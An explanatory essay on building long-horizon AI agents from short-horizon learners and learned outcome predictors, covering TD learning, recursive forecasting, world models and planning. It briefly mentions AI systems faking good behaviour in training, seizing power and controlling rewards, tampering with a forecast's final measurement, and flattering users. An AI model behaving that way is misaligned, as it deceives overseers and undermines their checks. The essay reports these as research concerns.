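# Building long-horizon agents from short-horizon learners and learned outcome predictors

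## The parts of the design and the problem it solves

A long-horizon agent is an AI system that chooses actions based on the long-term results it predicts for them, such as those a thousand steps later or at the end of a month-long project. The obvious way to build one is to have a system attempt long tasks repeatedly and reward it when they turn out well. Builders can also do it indirectly, by training one component on quick feedback to predict where actions lead and having another pick the action with the best predicted result. No component has to attempt a whole long task in training, but the combined system still chooses actions for their long-term results.

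Engineers care about this because long tasks are slow and expensive to train on. It also matters for safety, because a system with this design may be able to make long plans even if it has only trained on short tasks. People who know only how it was trained could therefore underestimate how far ahead it can plan.

### The reinforcement-learning loop

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto define the terms in "Finite Markov Decision Processes", a chapter of their textbook. An *agent* acts on an *environment*, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each step, the agent observes the current situation (the *state*) and takes an action. One step later, it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and observes a new state. A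 step can be as small as changing the voltage in a robot's motor or as large as deciding whether to go to graduate school.

One of their examples is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or recharge. Searching finds the most cans but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, the robot scores −3 and has to wait for rescue. So the value of searching now depends partly on how it affects the battery later.

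The rule by which an agent picks an action in each state is its *policy*. Reinforcement learning tries to find a policy with a high *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, usually with later rewards weighted down:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter.

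Many tasks are divided into *episodes*, such as single games of chess. An episode is one training run of the agent on a task, and only rewards received before it ends are counted. The *horizon* is how far into the future, in steps or in time, consequences still count toward a decision or a training signal. A *short-horizon* (or myopic) learner gets all its training feedback within one step or a short episode.

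An *outcome predictor* is a learned function that estimates what will eventually follow from a situation, an action or a plan. A predictor of expected return is a *value function*, written V(s) for a state s and Q(s, a) for taking action a in that state. A *world model* is a learned function that predicts the next situation, or a later one, given an action.

Value and reward can differ a good deal. In a small grid that Sutton and Barto use, an agent wanders at random and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 and then moves the agent to a square on the bottom edge, whose value is −1.3. With γ = 0.9, the first square's value is therefore 10 − 0.9 × 1.3, or about 8.8. A value is always a forecast for a particular policy, so a better policy than random wandering would have different values.

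### A four-week contract

Suppose a software agent has a four-week contract to maintain a shop's ordering system, and the client pays it each week according to how well the system ran. The system has a fault. The agent can patch the fault, which pleases the client at once but causes problems later, or take the system down for a week and overhaul it.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
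|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Overhaul | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

A learner whose episodes last one week learns the quick fix, which scores 4 to the overhaul's 0. With two-week episodes it would still learn the quick fix, which leads 5 to 4. At three weeks the overhaul leads 8 to 6, and a planner that counts all four weeks prefers it by 12 to 7.

Discounting has the same effect more gradually. At γ = 0.5 the quick fix is worth 4.875 and the overhaul 3.5; at γ = 0.9 they are worth about 6.4 and 9.8. The two options are equal when 3(γ + γ² + γ³) = 4, at γ ≈ 0.65. The one-week learner's arithmetic is correct, but its training leaves out the weeks in which the overhaul brings its benefits.

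### Why not train on the distant result itself?

The direct remedy is to make the episodes four weeks long, but the first problem with this is delay. An agent that works through one contract after another gets thirteen results a year. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, considers a company that wants a model to maximise the company's profit over the next year. The company could let the model act, wait a year, reward it according to the profit, and repeat this many times, but Carlsmith concludes that "there isn't enough time" for this.

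Running many attempts in parallel would help only where someone can copy the environment. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a machine-checkable task must also be "grindable" before labs can train on it cheaply. For example, a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project. If they all practised the same purchase on Amazon, the company would notice and block them, and building a convincing replica of the site takes a lot of labour.

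The signal also weakens as the reward gets further away. This is the fourth of six claims in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, 2022), which considers a system that takes a sequence of actions and gets a reward only after H steps. If each step carries some chance of a dead end, from which no later action can recover, the chance of getting any useful signal falls exponentially with H.

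If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of attempts survive ten steps, but only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6% (roughly one in 170), survive a hundred. Fewer than one in 28,000 survive two hundred. The 5% is just an illustration, and the survival rate depends heavily on it. At 1% per step, 37% of attempts survive a hundred steps, so the problem is much milder for a learner that is already fairly competent when long training begins.

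Barak and Edelman point out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, avoided the worst of this problem. A game allows few legal moves, and a program can return to an earlier position and try a different move, which is impossible in the real world.

Toby Ord measured the same difficulty in bits of information in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A pass-or-fail verdict carries one bit if the system passes half the time, and less otherwise. Ord guesses that an agent might write a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) on a task that takes a person an hour and a half, so the verdict provides less than a millionth of a bit per token. Ordinary language-model training, in which the model predicts the next token of existing text, provides about three bits per token for most of its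 course.

The two arguments compound. If only 0.6% of attempts succeed, a pass-or-fail verdict carries about 0.05 bits on average, because the result is nearly always failure. But Ord warns against relying too heavily on such numbers. They are upper limits on how much a model could learn, and a bit about whether the task succeeded may be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a hasty online comment.

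Barak and Edelman draw their fifth claim from this fading signal. They claim that there will be powerful AI systems whose training objective covers only a short span of actions or outputs, even if people then use those systems for long-running work. Their main example is next-token prediction. To the objection that a system could learn the rest on the job, they reply that training will determine many of its basic abilities, because it provides far more experience than a job does. A worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year, and they expected future systems to train on about a trillion, which is equivalent to half a million years of work (the essay has five million, which looks like a slip). They separately claim that the distant future is too unpredictable for superior foresight to be worth much.

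### Longer training since 2022

Developers now train models directly on tasks far longer than were common when that essay appeared. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Tencent on computer-terminal tasks that can take more than 300 tool calls. Their first training campaign rewarded only complete success, and the model never beat a baseline that had learned from examples. They then based the reward on how many of a task's separate checks each attempt passed, and the model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks. Better tasks may explain part of the gain, since the team also removed training tasks with hidden requirements or weak checks.

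In *QwenGyre*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained on attempts that last for hours and run to hundreds of interactions and nearly a million tokens. This raised the score of the company's flagship model, Qwen 3.8, from 52.5% to 58.5% on a benchmark of building whole software repositories. They also give credit for partial progress when an attempt runs out of time. *Long-MDR* (2026) trains research agents that make 75 or more tool calls. It lengthens the horizon in stages because long attempts are expensive and an untrained policy wastes them.

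Engineers can therefore limit how much the signal fades by starting with a capable model and by scoring more than the final result. The T1 team also used a *critic*, a value function that spreads the final score over the steps that led to it. The critic is a learned outcome predictor, but the team used it to shape training rather than to pick actions. The Alibaba team did without a critic by comparing several attempts at the same task.

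Delay is harder to overcome. These attempts last hours or not much longer, in settings where software can run many of them at once. More hardware won't make a four-week contract finish sooner. Ord, quoting the software developer Steve Newman, notes that a system trained on month-long projects with a pass-or-fail reward would learn one bit a month.

### Predictor, evaluator and chooser

The alternative is to forecast the distant result instead of waiting for it. A system that does this needs three parts:

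- The *predictor* takes a situation and a candidate action or plan, and estimates what will follow.
- The *evaluator* gives each predicted outcome a score.
- The *chooser* compares the candidates' scores and takes the action that comes out highest.

In symbols, the chooser looks for the action a that maximises Σ P(o | s, a) × U(o). P(o | s, a) is the predictor's probability that outcome o follows from action a in situation s, U(o) is the evaluator's score for that outcome, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes.

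For the ordering system, the predictor could learn from weekly records alone, since they include the outcome of each week. Some of those weeks begin with a patched system and others with an overhauled one. The predictor chains four one-week forecasts to get 4, 1, 1, 1 for the quick fix and 0, 4, 4, 4 for the overhaul. The evaluator adds these up to 7 and 12, so the chooser selects the overhaul, even though no part of the system has trained on a four-week contract.

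The three parts can be combined in fewer than three programs. A value function Q(s, a) merges the predictor with the evaluator, since its output is a score. A world model only predicts what will happen, so it needs a separate evaluator, but this makes it easier to reuse. If a client starts to care more about customer complaints than uptime, the evaluator must change, but the world model's forecasts can stay the same, provided they cover complaints. A value function would have to be retrained.

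A person can also fill one of the roles. Barak and Edelman describe an "AI advisor" that simulates the effects of a company's decisions while human leaders choose among them. They contrast it with an "AI CEO", whose long-range strategy people would have to follow on trust. The two can differ by little more than one part, since replacing the leaders with a routine that always takes the top-scoring option turns the advisor into an agent. Carlsmith thinks the shortage of time may push developers towards such agents, assembled from trained components, in which no training signal depends very directly on whether the whole system reaches its long-term goal.

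### Three horizons that are easy to confuse

How far ahead an agent looks can mean three things. The horizon of the training signal is how long after an action its consequences can still affect updates to the system. The horizon of the predictions is how far into the future the forecasts reach. The horizon of pursuit is how far in the future the agent's goals lie.

An agent that can predict long-term outcomes won't necessarily act for the long term. The contractor built from weekly records is trained on one-week signals but predicts and pursues outcomes over four weeks. If we kept its predictor and changed the evaluator to count only the first week's pay, the new agent would forecast the trouble in weeks two to four and still pick the quick fix.

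A short training signal doesn't put a limit on pursuit either. Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, imagines developers who train a model to collect as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes. The model might learn to want coins within ten minutes, or it might learn to want coins over all time, and both could earn the same reward. Barak and Edelman likewise distinguish a system's training objective from the goals it appears to follow in use, though they think short objectives make far-reaching goals less likely. (Their "long-term" is also longer than most: a decade of company strategy counts, and designing a bridge does not.)

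Even the horizon of the training signal can be hard to tell from a system's description. Carlsmith distinguishes the period that developers call an episode from the period over which training actually penalises a system for ignoring consequences. Training that runs from January to July cannot penalise a system for ignoring consequences more than six months after an action, because the updates have stopped by then. Within that limit, the two periods may still differ. Carlsmith describes an experiment by Krueger and colleagues (2020) in which an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Each day is an episode, and the learning algorithm nominally ignores rewards from later days. Simple agents trained with policy gradients, a common method, learned to take the point. With Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action has brought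 in so far, two of the five agents in a plot that Carlsmith reprints ended up giving points to the next day's agent almost 90% of the time. Carlsmith tentatively suggests that an agent that mostly gives also receives 10 points from the previous day on most days, and counts those points in its estimate for giving.

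## Training a long-range predictor from short-range feedback

Builders can train a predictor of long-term outcomes on finished cases, on its own later forecasts, or on single steps, in which case a program chains the one-step predictions together. These methods need different data and lead to different errors, so the best choice depends largely on what data the builder has.

### Learning from finished cases

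The most direct method is regression on completed outcomes. The builder pairs each past situation with its eventual outcome, then adjusts the predictor until its estimates fit those outcomes. For the ordering system, a record would contain the system's state in week 1, the choice between patch and overhaul, and the total payment by the end of week 4.

The training target here is always a real result rather than another forecast. But each record has to run to the end before it can be used, and a single result is a noisy estimate of the odds. If a candidate with a 70% chance of winning loses, the record contains only a loss, and it takes many similar cases to estimate the 70% accurately. *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* gives noise and delay as the reasons forecasting is hard for reinforcement learning.

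The builder also needs a score that is best, on average, when the forecast equals the true probability, such as the Brier score. It sums the squared differences between each outcome's forecast probability and its result, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.18 if the candidate wins and 0.98 if not. If the true chance is 70%, that forecast averages 0.42, while a forecast of 100% averages 0.6 and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

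Language models can be trained to forecast without part of this delay. A model's training text stops at some date (its cutoff), so the model doesn't know about later events even when their outcomes are already public. *OpenForecaster*, a language model for forecasting, was trained on events from after the cutoff, because training on events still in the future would mean waiting weeks or more for any useful signal. With this method, the builder has to keep later news out of whatever the model reads.

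*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B in this way. The model's Brier score improved by 27%, and it beat a Qwen model seven times its size. The gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened fell by half.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, also trained the model to look for its own evidence. They took 1,028 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, all with forecast dates after the release of their model, GLM-4.5-Air. At several dates before each event, the model searched the news published by then and gave probabilities, and the team scored every forecast against the final outcome. On 230 later events, the model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% and its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. A forecast that gave every answer equal probability would have scored 0.771. The market's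 forecasts were still better than the trained model's.

Training the model to forecast each event from several dates, rather than one, helped most with long-range forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the result, but by only 0.017 for those made within three days of it. Part of the gain may come from the model having nearly four times as many distinct situations to learn from.

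Ye and colleagues then gave the same articles to the trained and untrained models and found that most of the improvement came from better turning evidence into probabilities, and a smaller part from finding better articles. GRPO, a common training algorithm, compares several attempts at the same question and normally divides the differences in reward by their spread. In this experiment, the division made the probabilities too extreme but hardly changed which outcome the model ranked first, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

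Forecasting skill can last beyond the period covered by the training data. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), the last training result dates from December 2023 and the first test from May 2025. The trained 30-billion-parameter model scored 54.7, ahead of 52.4 for the best frontier model in the comparison. The choice of training questions also matters. The OpenForecaster team reports in *Curating the Future* that training on raw questions generated from daily news made performance worse, but that careful selection made the same material useful.

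But the window between a model's training cutoff and the present is a few years at most, so nobody can use it to train on results that take a decade to appear.

### Learning from the next forecast

*Temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning, doesn't wait for the final result. It trains each forecast on the forecast made one step later, when a little more is known:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

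Here s′ is the next state and r is the reward received on the way there. The target, r + γV(s′), is that reward plus the discounted forecast from s′. The bracket is the gap between the target and the old forecast, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that gap each update closes. Training a forecast on a later forecast is called *bootstrapping*.

Suppose a process always runs from A to B to C and then ends with a result of 1. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1. Each state's value starts at 0 and is updated as the process leaves that state.

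| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After pass 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After pass 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

On the first pass, only V(C) changes, because only C comes right before the result. On the second, V(B) moves from 0 to 0.25, halfway to C's value of 0.5. On the third, V(B) moves from 0.25 to 0.5, halfway to C's new value of 0.75, and V(A) rises above zero. After ten passes, V(A) is about 0.95.

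*A New View on Planning in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Roice, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) shows the same pattern in a small grid of four rooms. After one episode, a one-step TD learner had updated its estimate only for the last move before the goal, while a version that also keeps a fading memory of recent moves had updated its estimates for a sequence of moves leading up to it.

TD learning is slower than regression in this example, since regression with the same learning rate would have brought all three values to 0.875 in three passes. But TD learning is useful when no record covers the whole chain. If one record shows A leading to B, another shows B leading to C, and a third shows C leading to the result, TD can still learn that A is worth 1. It also reduces noise, because every case that passes through C improves the estimate for C, wherever the case began.

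TD learning spreads errors as well as knowledge. If V(C) is too high, V(B) and then V(A) will rise too, and they will come down only after V(C) does. Joining fragments also assumes that the description of each state includes everything that affects later outcomes. If the shop's records don't show whether a working system has had a patch or an overhaul, TD learning will give both cases the same average value, and the forecast will be wrong for each.

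A builder can rely less on forecasts by using an *n-step* target, which counts several real rewards before adding a forecast. In the chain, a three-step target reaches the result, so V(A) goes to 0.5 on the first pass. But the records then have to cover n steps, and the targets are noisier. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) cites earlier work that used such targets to reduce bootstrapping error in agents that choose several actions at a time.

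### Asking a model to forecast its own forecasts

*Recursive forecasting*, an April 2026 post by Arun for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a method for language models that is closely related to TD learning. It gets long-range forecasts from a model that aims only at rewards it will receive soon. Arun credits most of the ideas to a collaborator, Alex.

The post imagines a model in 2032 whose one-month forecasts are excellent. In training, its developers could wait a month and reward it for being right. They couldn't wait to see whether longer-range forecasts came true, so an automated judge graded those immediately on how good they looked. When someone asks for a three-month election forecast, the model produces polished reasoning that turns out to be wrong, even on points where its short-range record suggests it could have done better.

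Arun's remedy is to replace the three-month question with a chain of one-month questions:

- On 7 August, the model predicts what it will say in September about its October forecast.
- On 7 September, it predicts its October forecast, and the developers score the August answer against this one.
- On 7 October, it predicts the winner, and the developers score the September answer.
- On 7 November, the election result settles the score for October.

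Only the October forecast is compared with the actual outcome. But if the October forecast scores best when it is accurate, then the September forecast scores best when it predicts an accurate October forecast, and so on back to August.

In the TD formula, August is s and September is s′. The reward r is 0 because nothing has resolved yet, and γ is 1, so the error is V(s′) − V(s). The main difference is that TD learning is meant to teach a predictor something it doesn't yet know, while Arun mostly wants to draw out forecasts the model can already make. The developers explain the scoring to the model, which might improve its answers even before they train it on them.

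Some errors enter the chain only once. A model with little knowledge of elections will give a poor October forecast, but the earlier links don't make it worse. But a bias that acts at every link builds up. Arun considers a model that maximises its expected score plus a bonus of b × p, where p is the probability it gives to the hopeful outcome. If the score is −(p − outcome)², the Brier score for a single probability, the model's best forecast is always b/2 above the expected value of the next one. With b = 0.1 and true odds of 50%, the October forecast is 55%, September's is 60% and August's is 65%, so the bias grows linearly with the number of links. Under a logarithmic score it can grow exponentially, because each link multiplies a small probability by about 1/(1 − b).

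Training should reduce this bias, because each link's extra five points show up as an error when the next forecast arrives, and the update then reduces them. How much the bias shrinks depends on how strong it was at the start and how efficient the training is.

The proposal has several limits, most of which Arun states. The final check has to be sound, because otherwise the forecasts could agree with one another on any number. The method is therefore a bad way to predict whether AI systems will seize power, since those systems would control the rewards after a takeover. A weak measurement causes a milder version of the problem. If developers ask the predictor which auditing method will work best, and judge its answer on models they deliberately trained to misbehave, it will do well by naming the method that catches those models, even if that method misses real misbehaviour.

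The model also has to expect the developers to follow through, or it will go back to writing whatever scores well immediately. The forecast shouldn't influence the event, as a published election forecast might. Nobody should train another system to produce good forecasts, because that system might learn to tamper with the final measurement. The method also doesn't help with a short-sighted model that aims at something other than reward, such as flattering the user.

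Arun reports no experiment. The chain also gives rewards earlier without making the actual outcome known any earlier. A commenter on *Higher-order forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested a similar chain of yearly forecasts for a question about 2050. It would produce a score every year, but no forecast would be checked against the actual outcome until 2050. Until then, the method would depend on each forecaster expecting the later ones to try to be accurate. *Reciprocal scoring*, a method for human forecasters that Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes, relies on much the same expectation. It rewards each team for predicting the other teams' answers.

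### Running a one-step model forward

A builder can also train a world model to predict a single step and then run it repeatedly, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. Training data are easy to get because every recorded step is a complete example, regardless of who took it or what happened afterward, and the records don't need to include rewards. The trained model can also predict the results of action sequences that nobody has tried.

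The weakness is that small errors compound. In training, the model always starts from a true state, but in use, every step after the first starts from the model's own slightly wrong prediction, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Roice and colleagues warn that long runs can diverge or produce states that couldn't exist.

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives a short proof of how bad this can get. Let ε be the largest error that the model makes in one step from a correct starting point. Let L be the most by which one step of the model can stretch the distance between two states. Each step then multiplies the existing error by at most L and adds at most ε, so after K steps

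error ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

This adds up to ε(L^K − 1)/(L − 1), or Kε when L = 1. A one-step error of 0.01 gives these limits.

| | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| L = 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| L = 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

When L is below 1, old errors fade and the total error levels off. When L is even slightly above 1, the upper bound on the total error soon becomes too large to be useful. Real errors are often smaller than this bound because some cancel and most physical quantities can't grow indefinitely.

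Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, measured how prediction error grows on simulated bodies that walk, run or hop. One of the models they tested was MoSim, a motion simulator with some rigid-body physics built in. On a humanoid moving mostly under a skilled controller, its mean squared error was 0.69 after one step, 9.3 after 16, 17.5 after 100 and 20.4 after 200. That is a thirtyfold rise, or a little over fivefold in root-mean-square error, and most of it came in the first 100 steps. On a cheetah-like runner under the same kind of control, the mean squared error rose from 0.28 to 11.0 in 100 steps, and the calculation broke down before step 200.

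With random actions, the same type of model did much better on the runner. Its error levelled off at about 0.32 and was no higher at 200 steps than at 100. A builder therefore can't judge how far ahead a model can predict from its one-step error alone. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) compared the effects of the system, the data and the training, and found that the system's dynamics had the largest effect on the size and shape of the error.

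One-step training also gives all steps equal weight, although Li and colleagues show that when L is above 1, mistakes made early in a run have the largest effect on where it ends. They instead propose a model that predicts the end point directly. Another common approach runs the one-step model for only a few steps and uses a value function to estimate the rest. Song and colleagues point out that errors from those steps still carry over into the combined estimate, so running the model for longer isn't always better.

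Even a nearly perfect model needs an accurate initial state. *SJEPA* (2026) includes a second term in the bound, L^K times the error in the initial state, where K is the number of steps. At L = 1.1, fifty steps can multiply that error by 117. More training won't remove the error, because it comes from measuring the initial state.

### Where AI forecasters stand

AI systems now forecast public events about as well as skilled people do, at least over a few months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

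In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems level with top human forecasters on ForecastBench, its running set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) also says AI is now close to human performance, but compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

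Matching expert forecasters is also different from beating a market. *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench's market questions, finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters did worse than the market price available to them, and none demonstrably did better.

These results are weak evidence about which training method works best. According to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, the most successful approach in tournaments so far has been a general-purpose language model with no special training in forecasting, plus software that gathers relevant information.

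They also cover only short periods. The 297 questions that Metaculus scored in its spring 2026 tournament all concerned events between January and May. For longer forecasts, researchers have to use indirect checks. The OpenForecaster team tested whether a model's predictions for 2025 to 2028 obeyed the rules of probability, such as the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Training reduced violations by 15% on one overall measure and 4% on another, although violations of that particular rule increased. Predictions can also obey all these rules and still be wrong. In *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts*, Tereick argues for finding short-term questions that can stand in for distant ones, so that forecasters get feedback soon enough to use it.

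### How far ahead skill helps

Barak and Edelman base their doubts about long-range foresight on the first claim in their essay, that skill at processing information brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows. A forecast's error rises with distance until it levels off at the error of a simple rule of thumb. A sophisticated weather model does much better than a rule of thumb over the next few days, but further out its forecasts drift towards the seasonal average and the advantage disappears. They expect forecasts about companies and countries to follow a similar pattern. As further evidence, they cite Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives and politicians scored lower than people in professions with a shorter horizon, such as engineering and medicine.

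Vanessa Kosoy, replying in the comments, called this a misapplication of chaos theory. Chaos wipes out information about the starting point when a system moves within a bounded range and settles into a fixed long-run distribution, as weather settles into climate. Kosoy argued that wealth and technology are different because they have no upper limit at any scale that matters now, and centuries of growth haven't settled into a fixed distribution. This would leave plenty of room for a better planner to gain a lasting advantage. On the test scores, Kosoy replied that IQ stops being a useful measure towards the top of the range, where different people excel at different things.

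Barak answered that such a system has two components. One is a trend, which a fairly simple model captures best, and the other is chaotic and amounts to noise in the long run. Complex rules are more sensitive to noise, so in the long run the trend should account for most of the achievable accuracy. Kosoy wasn't persuaded without a more rigorous argument, and pointed out that fast and slow processes run at the same time and affect one another. A planner could start from the slow processes and work back to what it should do this week.

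Another commenter suggested that the skill needed for the best possible forecast keeps rising with distance, but the benefit of extra skill peaks somewhere in the middle, because everyone does well at short range and even the best forecast is poor at very long range. The dispute is then about where the peak lies. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which the best human forecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. So skill still improves forecasts of public events at ten months. It is much harder to say whether it does so at ten years, because hardly anyone has collected scored forecasts over that distance.

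A planner may not need to predict that far ahead. It has to know which action will turn out better, which can be easier than predicting the outcome of each. If the shop's payments rise and fall with the economy, a four-week forecast of income may be badly wrong, but the error will affect the patch and the overhaul equally, so their ranking won't change. The planner can also forecast again next week. *Improving judgments of existential risk* makes a similar point about people. Based on past tournaments, it predicts that the most useful forecasters of catastrophic risks will be those who keep updating their short-range beliefs in time to guide smaller decisions.

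## Turning predictions into actions

A predictor becomes part of an agent when a procedure uses its forecasts to choose actions. The five common procedures differ in the kind of predictor they require and in whether most of the computation happens during training or when the agent chooses an action.

### Taking the action with the highest value

The simplest procedure uses a value function, Q(s, a). The agent computes Q for every available action and takes the one with the highest value. In the contractor example, the values are 7 for the quick fix and 12 for the overhaul, so the agent chooses the overhaul. It doesn't simulate the four weeks, because each value already summarizes their outcome.

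This needs very little computing, since a neural network can often score every action in one pass. Continuous actions like motor voltages can't all be listed and scored, so they need an extra step, such as a second network that proposes an action. But the agent has nothing to check the scores against when it chooses. If the value function learned from a contractor who neglected systems after overhauling them, it will underrate the overhaul, and the agent won't detect the mistake.

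In 2016, Alexey Dosovitskiy and Vladlen Koltun developed *direct future prediction* and tested it on the shooting game Doom. For each action, their network predicted several measurements, such as the player's health and ammunition, at several later moments. The agent weighted these predictions according to its current goal and took the action with the highest total. It could therefore switch to a new goal by changing these weights, without retraining a value function.

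### Simulating plans and replanning

*Model-predictive control* uses a world model. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Propose many sequences of actions.
2. Run the world model forward along each sequence and score the predicted result.
3. Carry out the first action of the best sequence and discard the rest.
4. Observe what actually happened, and plan again from there.

Because each new plan starts from a fresh observation, forecast errors don't carry over from one plan to the next. Replanning can also make up for a short planning horizon, but only if the planner can still reverse its early choices. Suppose the contractor looks only two weeks ahead. In week 1 it chooses the quick fix, which would earn 5 over those two weeks, against 4 for an overhaul. If the client allows a shutdown in any week, the contractor can reconsider in week 2, when keeping the patch would earn 1 + 1 = 2 over the next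 two weeks and an overhaul would earn 0 + 4 = 4. It overhauls the system then and earns 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 12 over the whole contract, as much as if it had done so in week 1. If the client allows a shutdown only in week 1, the contractor has to keep the patch and earns 7.

The computation needed for planning is proportional to the number of sequences times their length, and the agent repeats it at every step. With ten possible actions, there are ten billion different ten-step sequences, so planners try only a sample of them.

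*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot planner from Meta that works this way. The researchers trained a network on internet video, then used it to build a world model from under 62 hours of robot-arm footage in four-second clips. The model predicts a compressed description of the next camera image instead of the image itself. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) gives the hypothesis behind this design, which is that such descriptions are easier to predict than raw observations. A user gives the robot a picture of the finished state, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted description is closest to that of the picture. It samples a batch of candidates, picks the best few, samples the next batch around them, and repeats this several times before the arm moves.

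In a timed comparison, the V-JEPA 2 planner looked one action ahead and tested ten batches of 800 candidates, so each action took 8,000 predictions and 16 seconds. A planner that used Cosmos, a video generator, took four minutes per action to make a tenth as many predictions. The Cosmos planner failed every pick-and-place trial, while the V-JEPA 2 planner succeeded in 80% of trials with a cup and 50% with a box.

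In two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, the V-JEPA 2 planner completed pick-and-place in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box. Octo, a model that imitates recorded movements, completed it in 15% and 10%. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the researchers gave the planner two pictures of intermediate stages. A planner that looks one action ahead needs this help because it can only make progress when each movement brings the scene closer to the target picture.

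Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the intermediate pictures in *RoboJEPA*. They trained world models of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 types of robot. Given only a picture of the final state, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object with a real arm, 50% at lifting one and 27% at pick-and-place. It took a few seconds to plan several steps ahead, using multiple processors. π0.5, a model that turns written instructions directly into movements, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53% of attempts at these tasks. The comparison is loose because the two systems had different training and different kinds of instruction, but planning clearly did worse at pick-and-place.

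The same team also had a simulated arm reach around a kitchen appliance. Moving straight towards the target leaves the arm stuck behind the appliance, so the planner has to accept a step that looks worse at first. With models trained on two-step predictions, larger models often did no better than smaller ones. The team then changed the last phase of training to use ten-step predictions and some sharper images, and performance rose steadily with training compute, though models below 300 million parameters still got stuck. Both changes may have helped, but the result fits the earlier finding that one-step accuracy is a poor guide to how far ahead a model can predict.

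### Searching a tree and valuing the leaves

A *tree search* uses the model to predict the result of each action from the current situation, then the result of each action that could follow, and so on to some depth. A value function estimates the reward that would come after each end point, or *leaf*. The search adds this estimate to the rewards along the path to that leaf, then returns the first action of the path with the highest total.

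Suppose the client allows a shutdown only in week 1, and the contractor searches two weeks ahead. The value function scores the remaining two weeks at 2 for a patched system and 8 for an overhauled one.

| | Pay in weeks 1 and 2, from the search | Pay in weeks 3 and 4, from the value function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Overhaul | 0 + 4 = 4 | 8 | 12 |

The totals are the same as in a full four-week search, so the contractor chooses the overhaul. Without the value function, the two-week search would have chosen the quick fix. The estimates don't need to be exact, because the overhaul's true lead for weeks 3 and 4 is 6 points, and the contractor chooses it as long as the value function puts that lead above 1. More generally, a search of any depth chooses as well as a search to the end if each leaf's value is correct for the best choices from that leaf on.

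This lets a long-horizon agent use a short search. The value function can be learned from one-step updates, as in TD learning, so neither the search nor the training has to cover the whole contract.

The number of positions to search grows exponentially with depth. In a game with 30 legal moves per turn, a full search four moves deep covers 810,000 positions, and one eight moves deep covers more than 650 billion. Programs such as AlphaZero therefore spend most of their search on moves that a trained policy rates as promising. This greatly reduces computation, but the search may miss a good move that the policy rates poorly. The search may also stop just before a disaster, in which case avoiding it depends entirely on the value function's estimate at that leaf.

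### Training a policy inside the world model

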